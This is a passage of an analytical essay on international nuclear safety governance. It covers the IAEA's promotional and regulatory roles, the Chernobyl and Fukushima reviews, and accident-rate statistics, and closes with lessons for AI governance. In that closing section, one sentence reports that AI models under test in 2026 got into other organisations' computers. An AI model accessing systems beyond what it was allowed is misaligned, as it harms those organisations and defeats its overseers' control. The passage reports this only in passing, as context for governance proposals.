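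The EU has not used its powers to create a common licence. The Commission's 2026 strategy on small modular reactors promotes closer cooperation between regulators, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU unveils SMR strategy*. Three regulators have already reviewed parts of Nuward, a French design, together, including passive cooling and the running of two reactors in one building. The Polish, Swedish and Dutch regulators joined for a second phase. World Nuclear News' *Second phase of Nuward review completed* notes that the exercise was not meant to replace any country's licensing review, so a company that wanted to build the reactor in all six countries would still need six licences.

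## The IAEA's double role as promoter and standard-setter

Since the 2014 directive, European law has barred nuclear regulators from taking instructions from bodies that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA, which was founded to promote nuclear energy, wrote many of the standards those regulators use.

### Objective and function

The IAEA's Statute makes the spread of nuclear energy the Agency's objective and safety one of its functions. Under Article II, the Agency must seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Safety first appears in Article III, where the sixth of the Agency's seven functions is to set standards that protect health and reduce danger to life and property.

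The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and sets safety standards, but it expects governments to keep promotion separate from regulation. Its review teams check whether a national regulator is "effectively independent" of organisations that promote nuclear technology. The comparison is not exact, because the IAEA does not license plants or regulate their operators. But if the IAEA weakened its standards or its reviewers softened their conclusions because they wanted more reactors built, many countries would be affected.

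The IAEA has separate departments for nuclear energy and nuclear safety, each under its own deputy director general. Both report to the Director General, who also issues the Safety Guides. Before 2011, Japan's regulator and energy agency were similarly under one minister. The Director General works under the Board of Governors, and the Statute reserves ten of the Board's seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology.

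### Where the money goes

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) divides the IAEA's work into six programmes. Member states fund the regular budget through compulsory contributions. The last column adds technical cooperation projects and work for which the IAEA still needs voluntary donors.

| Programme | Regular operating budget, 2026 (€ million) | Share | All sources (€ million) |
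|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% | 223.7 |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% | 117.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% | 152.8 |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 11% | 91.3 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% | 139.1 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% | 34.6 |

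Salaries and benefits take up 74% of the regular operating budget, so the budget shares also roughly show how the Agency divides its staff. Safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, take by far the largest share.

How much of the budget counts as promotion depends on the definition. The three programmes that spread the use of nuclear technology together receive 29%, almost three times as much as safety and security. But much of that money supports cancer treatment and projects on food and water, which have little to do with reactors, and the nuclear power programme also covers waste and the dismantling of old plants. About a quarter of the money for technical cooperation projects goes to safety. The two budget lines closest to power plants are similar in size, with €12.2 million for the safety of nuclear installations and €11.0 million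 for nuclear power.

The IAEA's work on the safety of installations also depends on donors. For 2026 it sought €8.0 million from governments for this work, on top of its regular budget and technical cooperation funding.

### Campaigning for nuclear power

Rafael Grossi has promoted nuclear power more actively than the job of Director General requires. In 2023 the IAEA took part in COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai, where governments for the first time named nuclear power among the technologies to accelerate. In March 2024 Grossi and the Belgian prime minister hosted national leaders in Brussels for a summit on nuclear energy. He also pressed the World Bank to drop its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power, and signed a partnership with the bank after it did so in June 2025. The Agency's Atoms4NetZero programme helps governments plan for nuclear power as a way to cut emissions.

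In his foreword to the budget, Grossi cited governments' pledges to triple nuclear capacity and warned that demand for the Agency's work, including on safety, would grow with it. The IAEA proposed a budget that would keep pace with inflation, but member states froze it in nominal terms, cutting €51 million from the proposal over two years. G-77 (2026), speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, described the freeze for 2027 as another reduction of 3.8%. Grossi's campaign has helped to create work for national regulators and the IAEA's safety staff, while member states have cut what the staff can spend on it in real terms. This shortfall is a more tangible risk than a biased report, and member states are mostly responsible for it.

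### Two reports on Chernobyl

The IAEA's best-known mistaken safety judgement is in its first report on Chernobyl. Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts from 62 countries in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. The following week, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), now the International Nuclear Safety Group, wrote up the meeting in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1.

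INSAG placed most of the blame on the operators, attributing the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" made worse by certain features of the reactor. It also discussed the design, including the reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* said the Soviet report had conceded some of these design problems.

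INSAG based the main body of its report on what it called the "excellent descriptions" by Soviet experts, some of whom stayed in Vienna to answer questions while it wrote. It praised their "frank and open presentation" but warned that a report prepared so fast was unlikely to be right in every detail.

Western analysts soon found that the published figures did not fully explain the power surge, and some suspected the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when the rods came down to stop the reactor, the graphite pushed this water out and raised the power at the bottom of the core before the absorber could lower it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987.

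INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. The revision relied largely on two newer Soviet investigations and withdrew several charges against the operators.

| Charge in INSAG-1 | Correction in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed at the time |
| They switched off the automatic shutdown that would have followed the loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
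| They disabled the shutdown triggered by the water level in the steam drums | They had not done so |
| They withdrew too many control rods | They had, and this was more dangerous than INSAG had understood |

INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power. But it put much more weight on the design, and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. INSAG-1 had hardly mentioned the regulator. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov rejected even the revised version and blamed only the reactor's designers. He had supervised the test and gone to prison for the accident, so he had an obvious interest in blaming them.

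One of the two Soviet investigations, commissioned by the nuclear regulator, explained how INSAG had gone wrong. Reports to the government's inquiry had identified some of the defects by early June 1986, nearly three months before the Vienna meeting, but Soviet officials left those defects out of the papers they gave the IAEA. INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet side had disclosed the features of the rods. It also admitted that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop others.

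INSAG-1's bias toward blaming the operators came from the Soviet government, and the IAEA's wish to promote nuclear power is a poor explanation for it. A promoter outside the Soviet Union had reason to blame the reactor design instead, because no Western country used it for power plants, while every country has operators who can make mistakes. The IAEA was at fault for trusting a member state that it needed. INSAG did not publish a correction until five years after the Soviet experts had acknowledged the problem with the rods.

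### The water at Fukushima

Water that has touched melted fuel has accumulated in tanks at Fukushima Daiichi since the accident. TEPCO treats it with a system called ALPS, which removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water. In April 2021 Japan's government decided to dilute the treated water and discharge it into the Pacific over about 30 years. It then asked the IAEA to review the plan's safety.

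The order of these events shaped the review, which the IAEA limited to the discharge into the sea, in line with Japan's request. The review therefore did not compare the discharge with storing the water for longer or using it to make concrete. According to *Publication of the IAEA Report* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, IAEA staff worked with 11 outside experts, including one each from China, South Korea and Russia.

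In July 2023 the IAEA found Japan's plan to discharge treated water from Fukushima consistent with international safety standards and expected it to have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". Grossi wrote in the *Director General's Foreword* that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of Japan's policy. He presented the report in person to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida seven weeks before the discharges began, and many people took it as approval. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA gives blessing to Fukushima plan to discharge treated water* (2023) said the Agency had "effectively endorsed" the plan's safety.

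CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, instead emphasised Grossi's disclaimer and quoted a line in which the IAEA and its members decline responsibility for consequences of the report's use. That line is a standard notice that also appears in INSAG-7, so it is not evidence of how confident the Agency was in this review. China's government objected that the IAEA had not examined whether Japan should discharge the water at all, and banned Japanese seafood when the discharges started.

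Hiyaw, citing the Fiji Times, reports a criticism by Arjun Makhijani, a member of an expert panel that advised the Pacific Islands Forum, a group of Pacific states. The IAEA's own principles require any activity that exposes people to radiation to do more good than harm, and Makhijani said the Agency had abandoned its responsibility to check this. IAEA standards leave that judgement to governments, since it depends on costs and alternatives as well as doses. The strongest objection to the review is that the Agency could still have asked how Japan had reached its judgement, and what it had done to consult the neighbours who would receive the water and none of the benefit.

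Objections to the measurements are weaker. The IAEA has a laboratory at the plant, and by spring 2026 its staff had found tritium far below Japan's limit in all 19 batches they had checked. After China and Japan agreed in September 2024 on wider sampling, other countries' laboratories also began to test the water before its release. They sampled the 14th batch in June 2025, and laboratories in Belgium, China, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland obtained results consistent with those of the IAEA and TEPCO, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA chose the laboratories and this check covered only one batch, but China and Russia would have had good reason to publicise a discrepancy.

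Japan has made good use of the review, which its foreign ministry calls extremely important for the public's understanding of the discharges, in Japan and abroad. The IAEA accepted an arrangement in which a government that has already made an unpopular decision can ask it to examine only how the decision will be carried out, then cite the findings in defence of the decision itself.

### What cooperation buys

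Defenders of the double role usually argue that the IAEA needs access and expertise, and gets both by working with states that want nuclear energy. Under the Statute, members "should" share whatever information they judge helpful, so the Agency depends on their goodwill. Most people who understand reactors have worked for companies or governments that run them. Countries with no reactors join the IAEA for help with medicine or agriculture, and then also take part in its safety work.

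Chernobyl supports part of this argument. Within four months of the accident, the secretive Soviet government sent its scientists to Vienna to answer questions, which it might not have done for a body it regarded as hostile. Soviet experts also carried out the two investigations that let INSAG correct its first report, and the IAEA translated and published both in full.

But this is a defence of close relations with nuclear states, and the IAEA could keep those without campaigning for new plants. WENRA does not promote nuclear power, yet its member regulators get detailed information about one another's reactors.

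The IAEA has its own regulator, a staff member who oversees the use of radiation at its laboratories in Austria and Monaco. At Grossi's request, an IRRS team reviewed this arrangement in the autumn of 2024, the first such mission to an organisation that does not belong to a single state. The team consisted of ten regulators from ten countries and two IAEA staff members, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The team found the regulatory programme well established, but advised the IAEA to consider formal arrangements to protect the regulator's independence and to check that it had enough staff and money. It also suggested rating events at the laboratories on INES.

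IRRS teams find much the same weaknesses in national regulators, and the IAEA deserves credit for inviting the criticism. But the mission dealt only with radiation in the Agency's own operations, and did not consider whether the person who campaigns for nuclear power should also present the IAEA's findings on safety.

### Why nobody has split the Agency

Governments have separated the two roles at home. The United States Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, and Japan took its regulator out of the industry ministry after Fukushima. Greenpeace and other opponents of nuclear power have long argued for a similar separation at the IAEA. Governments could remove the promotion of nuclear power from the IAEA's Statute or move the safety standards and reviews to a new organisation.

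Changing the Statute takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, or 120 of the present 180, so 61 members could block an amendment on promotion by not accepting it. In 1999 the conference approved a much less controversial amendment to enlarge the Board, but a quarter of a century later too few members had accepted it for it to take effect.

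Ending the IAEA's promotional role would probably meet opposition. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from countries that already have it. Many developing countries see this help as what they get in return for accepting inspections, and would regard an IAEA that only inspected and regulated as a breach of that bargain. Governments that want the inspections to continue, including those that care little for nuclear power, have good reason not to challenge the promotional role.

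A new safety agency could be set up under its own treaty, outside the IAEA's Statute, but it would need money from governments that have just frozen the IAEA's budget. In the debate on the 2027 budget, the EU stressed the Agency's work on safety, security and safeguards, while the G-77 recalled that the existing budget was the product of "significant compromise". Dividing the Agency would mean renegotiating that whole compromise.

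A split would also have changed little in the two cases above. A body devoted purely to safety would still have depended on Soviet scientists in 1986 and on an invitation from Japan in 2021. To do better, it would have needed the rights to demand documents and to set the scope of its own reviews, powers that governments have refused to give the IAEA.

Some improvements need no amendment. The IAEA could decline to review how a government carries out a decision unless it is also allowed to examine the government's justification for it. The head of the safety department, rather than the Director General, could present the findings. The Agency has already loosened its control over the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG). In 2003 it widened the group's remit to include advising regulators, companies and the public as well as the Director General. According to INSAG, it still gives that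 advice through the IAEA's offices.

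## Whether the international system has made reactors safer

People who argue about how to reform the IAEA assume that its work affects reactor safety. The best evidence for this would show that the standards, treaties and reviews had reduced severe accidents.

Researchers cannot measure the international system's effect on safety by comparing countries inside it with countries outside it, because every country with an operating nuclear plant had joined the Convention by 2005, every commercial operator belongs to WANO, and anyone can read the IAEA's standards. Comparing countries by how actively they take part could mislead, because the more active ones may also have richer operators and stronger regulators. Countries also learn from each other's accidents without any treaty.

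The most convincing evidence comes from cases where a government or operator did something it had previously refused to do, such as closing a reactor or changing a law, and the outside pressure is easy to identify. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because many other things changed over the same years.

### Counting accidents

The simplest before-and-after test is to count severe accidents, meaning those that destroyed or melted a large part of a power reactor's core. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened before the end of 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi is the only one since. Fukushima counts as one accident because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

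According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review for 1986* (1987), the world's reactors had run for a total of 4,210 reactor-years by the end of 1986. The total had reached about 20,200 by the end of 2024 (IAEA 2025), so roughly 16,000 reactor-years came after Chernobyl.

| Period | Reactor-years | Severe accidents | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Range compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
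| To the end of 1986 | 4,210 | 2 | 4.8 | 0.6 to 17 |
| 1987 to 2024 | About 16,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 to 3.5 |

The rate fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, but rare events come in clusters and gaps by chance. The last column allows for this using the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur when the average rate is constant. If a period had two accidents, the true average for a period of that length could be anything from 0.24 to 7.2. Below 0.24, the chance of two or more accidents would be less than 2.5%, and above 7.2, the chance of two or fewer would be less than 2.5%. For one accident, the range is 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing these numbers by the reactor-years gives the ranges in the table, which overlap widely.

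At the earlier average rate, the world would have had seven or eight severe accidents since 1986. At the bottom of the earlier range, it would have had about one, which is what happened.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. The period up to 1986 contains 21% of all reactor-years. If the accident rate had never changed, the chance that at least two of the three accidents fell in that period would be about 11%, above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance. The world's reactors would have to run until about 2050 without another severe accident for the figure to fall below 5%.

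The choice of dividing line also favours the later period. Starting the count after Chernobyl is natural because the accident prompted most of the international system, but it puts the worst accident in the "before" group. Moving the line back one year, to the end of 1985, leaves one severe accident before it and two after it. Reactors had accumulated 3,825 reactor-years by then, according to *PRIS* (White, 1986), an article on the IAEA's reactor database. The severe accident rate then falls by only about half, from 2.6 to 1.2 per 10,000 reactor-years.

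The result also depends on which accidents count. Adding smaller fuel melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would make the early record worse and the improvement clearer. But operators have since retired those early designs, so better technology could explain the improvement as easily as international review.

### Larger databases of smaller accidents

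Including less serious accidents gives a larger sample. Wheatley and colleagues did this by estimating the cost of each of their 174 accidents in 2013 dollars, including lost output, clean-up, evacuation and fines, plus $6 million for each death. Because records of less costly accidents are incomplete, they based their main results on those costing at least $20 million. They divided the number of such accidents each year by the number of reactors in operation, then fitted a curve to see how the rate had changed since 1970.

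The rate of costly accidents fell over the whole period and dropped significantly around Chernobyl. Any further decline was too small to distinguish from chance. From 1990 to 2014 there were about 3.4 costly accidents per 1,000 reactors a year. The estimate for 2015 was two to three per 1,000 reactors, or about one a year worldwide. Regional rates differed by up to a factor of three.

The size of accidents changed earlier, around 1980, when the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million. But the most expensive accidents became more extreme, and Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the damage in the database. Costs in the 1980s followed much the same pattern as those after 1990. The researchers suggested that the reforms after Three Mile Island had suppressed moderate-sized accidents. Those were largely national reforms in the United States, such as new emergency procedures and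 a full copy of each plant's control room for training.

The frequency of accidents dropped in the late 1980s, but WANO carried out its first pilot review in 1992 and the Convention took effect in 1996. This timing does not suggest that international reviews were the main cause. The Chernobyl accident could have changed the behaviour of operators and national regulators directly, without the IAEA's involvement. The accident rate stayed level while WANO's reviews and the Convention were growing, though the data cannot rule out that a level rate is an achievement for an ageing fleet, or that better reporting has hidden a continued fall.

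In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette extended the database to 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. They concluded that nuclear power was getting safer in that accidents were rarer, but estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. A year earlier, they had estimated a 50% chance within 50 years. The estimate is this unstable because it depends on a handful of accidents, with the ten most expensive accounting for about 94% of all costs. It also assumes that operators made no improvements after Fukushima, so it cannot measure what the stress tests or the IAEA's Action Plan achieved.

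Studies that estimate risk from past accidents face two objections. The first is that they disagree with engineers' calculations. Engineers normally estimate accident risk by working out the ways a plant could fail and assigning a probability to each, and studies of past accidents almost always find the resulting figures much too low. Specialists in the method reply that many of the calculations leave out hazards from outside the plant, so there is no real contradiction. The second objection is that the industry learns from every accident, so the past is a poor guide to the future. Wheatley and his colleagues answered that insurers face the same problem with drivers and companies and still find stable patterns. This is a fair defence of the frequency estimates, which rest on about a hundred accidents, but a weaker one for the largest accidents, since insurers have far more claims to work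 with.

Their most striking claim is that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", a separate class of runaway disaster that the pattern of smaller accidents would not predict. If so, reviewers could remove ordinary faults for years without making the worst accidents much rarer. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on the four accidents that scored between 7 and 8 on Smythe's scale. These were Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, and the scores for the last two depend on his doubtful release figures. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a further test using the same scale, also concluded that the largest accidents are dragon kings, but acknowledged that the shape of the data weakened its tests of the 20 largest.

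### Everyday performance

Reactors run better than they used to. Worldwide, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from nearly two per reactor a year around 1990 to well under one by the mid-2000s. At American plants, the combined radiation dose of all workers fell from nearly 8 person-sieverts per reactor in 1980 to less than 1 in 2010. WANO's Peter Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International, without giving figures, that performance on the main indicators had improved steadily since WANO was founded and that most of the industry had reached its goals.

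An unplanned shutdown matters for safety because it means something went wrong and because it tests the cooling systems. But operators have a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns even if nobody reviews their plants. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1.2 million a day at $50 per megawatt-hour, and its main costs continue when it stops.

Some of the improvement also began too early for WANO to have caused it. More than half of the fall in American workers' doses came by 1990, when the pressure on plants was from the NRC and INPO. Between 1977 and 1985, White reported, Japanese plants greatly reduced the output they lost to unplanned stoppages. Japanese rules required a long maintenance shutdown every year, so operators could gain little by shortening planned work and concentrated on preventing unplanned stoppages.

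Retiring old plants explains some of the trend but probably not most of it. Of the 653 reactors that had run by the end of 2024, well over 200 have closed, including many early designs, but the remaining fleet is not young. The IAEA's *Age Distribution* lists about 200 reactors that are at least 40 years old, nearly half of the 415 now in operation according to GRS, a German research organisation for reactor safety. Reactors that have run for 30 to 50 years produce most of the world's nuclear electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. Their operators had time to fix the plants' weaknesses, so the indicators should have improved even if no reactor had closed.

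The indicators also measure only faults that happen often enough to count. Japan's plants were reliable for decades, but that record did not show that the sea wall at Fukushima Daiichi was too low.

The IAEA already has data for a better test. Since 1971 it has recorded the date, length, cause and lost energy of every shutdown and reduction in output, and by June 1986 it had more than 20,500 records. White wrote then that much work remained in analysing them. They would allow a comparison between plants that hosted an OSART mission and similar plants that did not, which has not yet been made. The comparison would show whether reviews improve the things reviewers look at, though it would not measure the risk of a meltdown.

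### Closing reactors in return for membership

The European Union required three countries to close eight early Soviet-designed reactors before or soon after they joined. This is the clearest case of foreign governments changing the risk from reactors, and it did not involve peer review.

| Plant | Reactors closed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 4 | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 |
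| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |

The Ignalina reactors belonged to the same family as Chernobyl's, and the other six had no full containment building. The European Court of Auditors later put EU support for dismantling the reactors and dealing with the consequences of closing them at €3.8 billion from 1999 to 2020, or about €475 million per reactor.

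None of the three countries was eager to comply. Ignalina supplied about 70% of Lithuania's electricity, and in an October 2008 referendum nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep it running, but the result did not count because turnout was slightly below half. In January 2009, when Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine, Slovakia announced it would restart a Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier, then backed down. *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, published by the American campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, lists Lithuania as one of only five countries or territories to give up nuclear power.

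In 1993, Bulgaria accepted a grant for safety improvements from a fund run by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and promised to close its four oldest reactors once it had other sources of electricity. All four were still running in 2002, when an IAEA mission found that the two newer ones had reached a standard similar to that of upgraded plants of the same age elsewhere. The EU still insisted on closure because it judged that the design could not be brought up to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost. The promise of EU membership led Bulgaria to close the reactors, which the grant had not done, even though the IAEA's findings had weakened the case for closing the newer two.

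Armenia had no such offer. It closed its two Soviet-designed reactors in 1989, after a devastating earthquake the previous December, but restarted one in 1995 because it was desperately short of electricity. The EU wanted the reactor closed and offered about €100 million, which Armenia considered far too little to replace it. Armenia instead extended the reactor's life with Russian finance. It has also hosted IAEA missions and accepted Western equipment and training, so the reactor is probably safer than it was in 1995, but it still has no full containment building. JAIF lists the reactor as operating in 2026 and supplying 28.9% of the country's electricity in 2024.

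Comparing Armenia with the three new EU members is not a fair test of peer review. Lithuania could import power from its neighbours, whereas Armenia's borders with Turkey and Azerbaijan were closed. The reviews and assistance were also meant to improve the reactor, not to close it. But the comparison shows roughly how much it takes to make a government give up a reactor it relies on. Russia had 11 Chernobyl-type reactors in 2010 and has since closed four, each after 45 years of operation and on a schedule Russia set itself.

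No one can measure how much safety the EU gained from closing the eight reactors, which might have run for decades without an accident. The closures removed a risk that the EU's own experts considered unacceptable, but EU taxpayers paid part of the cost, and Lithuania had to replace Ignalina's output partly with imports and fossil fuels.

### What Western assistance paid for

Governments also spent heavily on Soviet-designed reactors that stayed open. GAO reported that the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in the countries that ran them. Since the Chernobyl accident, the United States alone had spent over $770 million in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Armenia and several other countries. The EU had spent over $1.9 billion on nuclear safety abroad since 1991. These figures may overlap, so they cannot be added together.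 A new shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor had its own fund. As of 2007, the shelter was estimated to cost $1.2 billion, of which the United States had pledged $203 million.

None of this money supported the Convention, whose review meetings cost very little by comparison. The US Department of Energy concentrated on physical improvements to reactors, while the NRC worked to increase the ability and standing of the countries' regulators. A new pump or fire door is certain to change a plant, whereas advice may not. But GAO's figures cover only spending, so they do not show how much each dollar reduced the risk of an accident.

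Assistance also weakened the case for closure, because a government that had just received new safety equipment could argue, as Bulgaria did, that its reactor was now safe enough. Donors still had reason to pay, because a reactor that a country cannot afford to close will keep running with or without new equipment. Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last working reactor in December 2000, after a 1995 agreement with the G7 countries and the EU that included money for its energy sector.

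### Defenders and critics of the soft system

The idea of an international authority with real power over reactors predates commercial nuclear power. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan from 1946, proposed an international body that would own and manage all dangerous nuclear activities and leave only the safe ones to individual countries. The Soviet Union rejected a proposal based on it that year.

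Writing in 1997, Washington defended peer review as a realistic alternative because governments were suspicious of outside interference but their experts were willing to learn from colleagues. She predicted, two years before the Convention's first review meeting, that such reviews, combined with peer pressure and public scrutiny, could be effective in getting countries to follow common standards. Peer pressure has since worked where reviewers had a common method and the regulators under review had legal powers, as in the European stress tests. Public scrutiny has been much weaker than she envisaged because the Convention's debates and WANO's reports are still confidential.

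The critics' case became stronger after Fukushima. Japan had an experienced operator and a long-established regulator, and it participated in every part of the international system, yet nobody abroad made it confront the weaknesses in its institutions. Critics conclude that reviews conducted only at a country's invitation are not enough.

Few critics now want to replace national regulators. People living near a plant expect a body answerable to their own government to regulate it, and governments will not give up control over so much of their electricity. The stronger proposals since 2022 would keep national licensing but let the IAEA inspect any plant when it sees fit, publish its findings and press for corrections. Proponents point out that states have already accepted wider inspections to check that they are not making nuclear weapons. They also cite aviation, where countries write their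 own rules above a binding international minimum.

The comparison with weapons inspections overlooks the main difficulty, which is that states have less reason to accept safety inspections. They accept weapons inspections because each wants to be sure that its rivals are not secretly arming. A neighbour's unsafe reactor is a less pressing threat, and most governments with reactors believe their own plants are sound. New inspection powers would probably require an amendment to the Convention, and governments could not agree even on the narrower Swiss proposal in 2015.

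Defenders and critics also disagree about why unsafe conditions persist. If regulators mostly lack knowledge, collegial review is a good remedy, and more compulsion would make them less open. If they know about a problem but find it too expensive or embarrassing to fix, advice will not help much. Japan had both problems. NISA knew it had excused operators from planning for station blackouts, while many at TEPCO seem to have believed that a huge tsunami was too unlikely to worry about. Inspectors entitled to see documents might have found TEPCO's trial calculations of tsunami heights, but they would still have had to recognise them as a warning.

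### Changed behaviour and mere approval

Participants speak well of nearly every part of the system. The table leaves that approval aside and lists signs that somebody acted differently.

| Part of the system | Evidence that behaviour changed | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU membership conditions | Eight reactors closed, some against public opinion | How likely an accident at them was |
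| EU stress tests | Regulators ordered new generators and other equipment | Which upgrades regulators would have ordered anyway |
| Western assistance | New equipment, and training for regulators | How far the risk fell |
| IAEA transport rules | Binding rules for air, sea and land carriers copy them | Whether the same could work for reactors |
| IAEA missions | Plants act on most findings; Japan rewrote its inspection law after the 2016 mission | What happens at plants that never invite a mission |
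| Euratom directives | Governments passed the required laws and held regular reviews | Whether any reactor became safer as a result |
| WANO reviews | Performance scores rose in the 1990s | How much was due to the reviews |
| The Convention | Chinese and Pakistani officials credit it with making their regulators more independent | Whether those officials are right |
| IAEA Action Plan | Governments reported upgrades | Most had other causes |

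The first two rows have the strongest evidence because governments and operators that refused to comply could be penalised. The EU could deny a country membership, and a national regulator could withdraw an operator's licence.

The Convention has the largest gap between approval and evidence of results. GAO's survey found wide approval, but few specific changes are on record. This may be partly because a government that strengthens its regulator before a review meeting, to avoid awkward questions, will usually present the change as its own idea. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing the dates of new nuclear laws and budget increases with the dates of the review meetings. If the Convention makes governments act, more of the changes should fall in the year or so before governments have to report.

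## What proposals for AI safety cooperation take from the nuclear case

People who want international rules for artificial intelligence often take the nuclear system as a model. Most of them worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies train in very large data centres. These models can help with hacking and might help someone make a biological weapon. In 2026, models that two American developers were testing also got into other organisations' computers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

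### The "IAEA for AI" of 2023

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) reports that some academics, companies and governments called for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023, as did the Pope and the UN Secretary-General. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar in a blog post. Belfield supports the idea but concedes that nobody had a substantive plan at the time.

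Most proposals for AI safety cooperation that draw on the nuclear case refer to the IAEA's safeguards inspectors, not its safety teams. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) ties safeguards inspections to the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives states a reason to let the inspectors in. Reactor safety has no such bargain, so a country that never invites an IAEA safety team loses only the team's advice.

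Writers on AI often confuse nuclear safety with nuclear safeguards. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write standards, monitor the largest training runs and eventually inspect data centres. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. In support, he writes that the IAEA monitors the safety of power plants to make sure firms and states comply with agreed safeguards. But only the IAEA's safeguards inspectors have rights of access, and they look for missing uranium and plutonium, not for safety flaws such as a sea wall that is too low.

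*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the IAEA with "rigorous inspections" and cites the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the two emergency conventions as part of a blueprint for AI. An AI agreement modelled on the Convention on Nuclear Safety would have regular meetings but no inspectors.

The weapons precedent was still prominent in 2026. Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thought an AI agency like the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a strong objection to copying safeguards but a weaker one to copying the safety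 system, which tries to make plants safer wherever they are, not to limit who has them.

### What later work takes from reactor safety

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, arms races or international control, but a newer group looks at how countries regulate nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Proposals in this newer group would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, much as a reactor operator must satisfy its regulator before building. They would also have one outside body with a clear mandate audit developers, and would settle in advance which incidents developers must report. One proposal would have public bodies run the tests most critical to safety, while private auditors check a company's management and security under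 public supervision.

Hatz found this group quite optimistic, probably because its authors mostly ask for national regulation, which the nuclear industry has had for decades, and don't have to address the harder question of what governments would accept from abroad.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that auditors examine developers' safety culture, and cites the IAEA's visits to nuclear sites as a precedent. Such visits can miss serious problems. In 2007, IAEA reviewers in Japan praised the regulator's openness but never saw its worst habits.

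Other authors look to nuclear operators' own associations. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. They argue that such groups can use the companies' expertise to reduce risks without overburdening them. Microsoft, itself an AI developer, published a study of testing in the nuclear industry by Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*.

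*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the American nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It explains that insurance premiums and the NRC's licensing power reinforce INPO's peer pressure, and some scholars think the system would decay without the constant threat of more regulation. An AI association that copied only INPO's reviews would lack most of what makes nuclear operators act on them.

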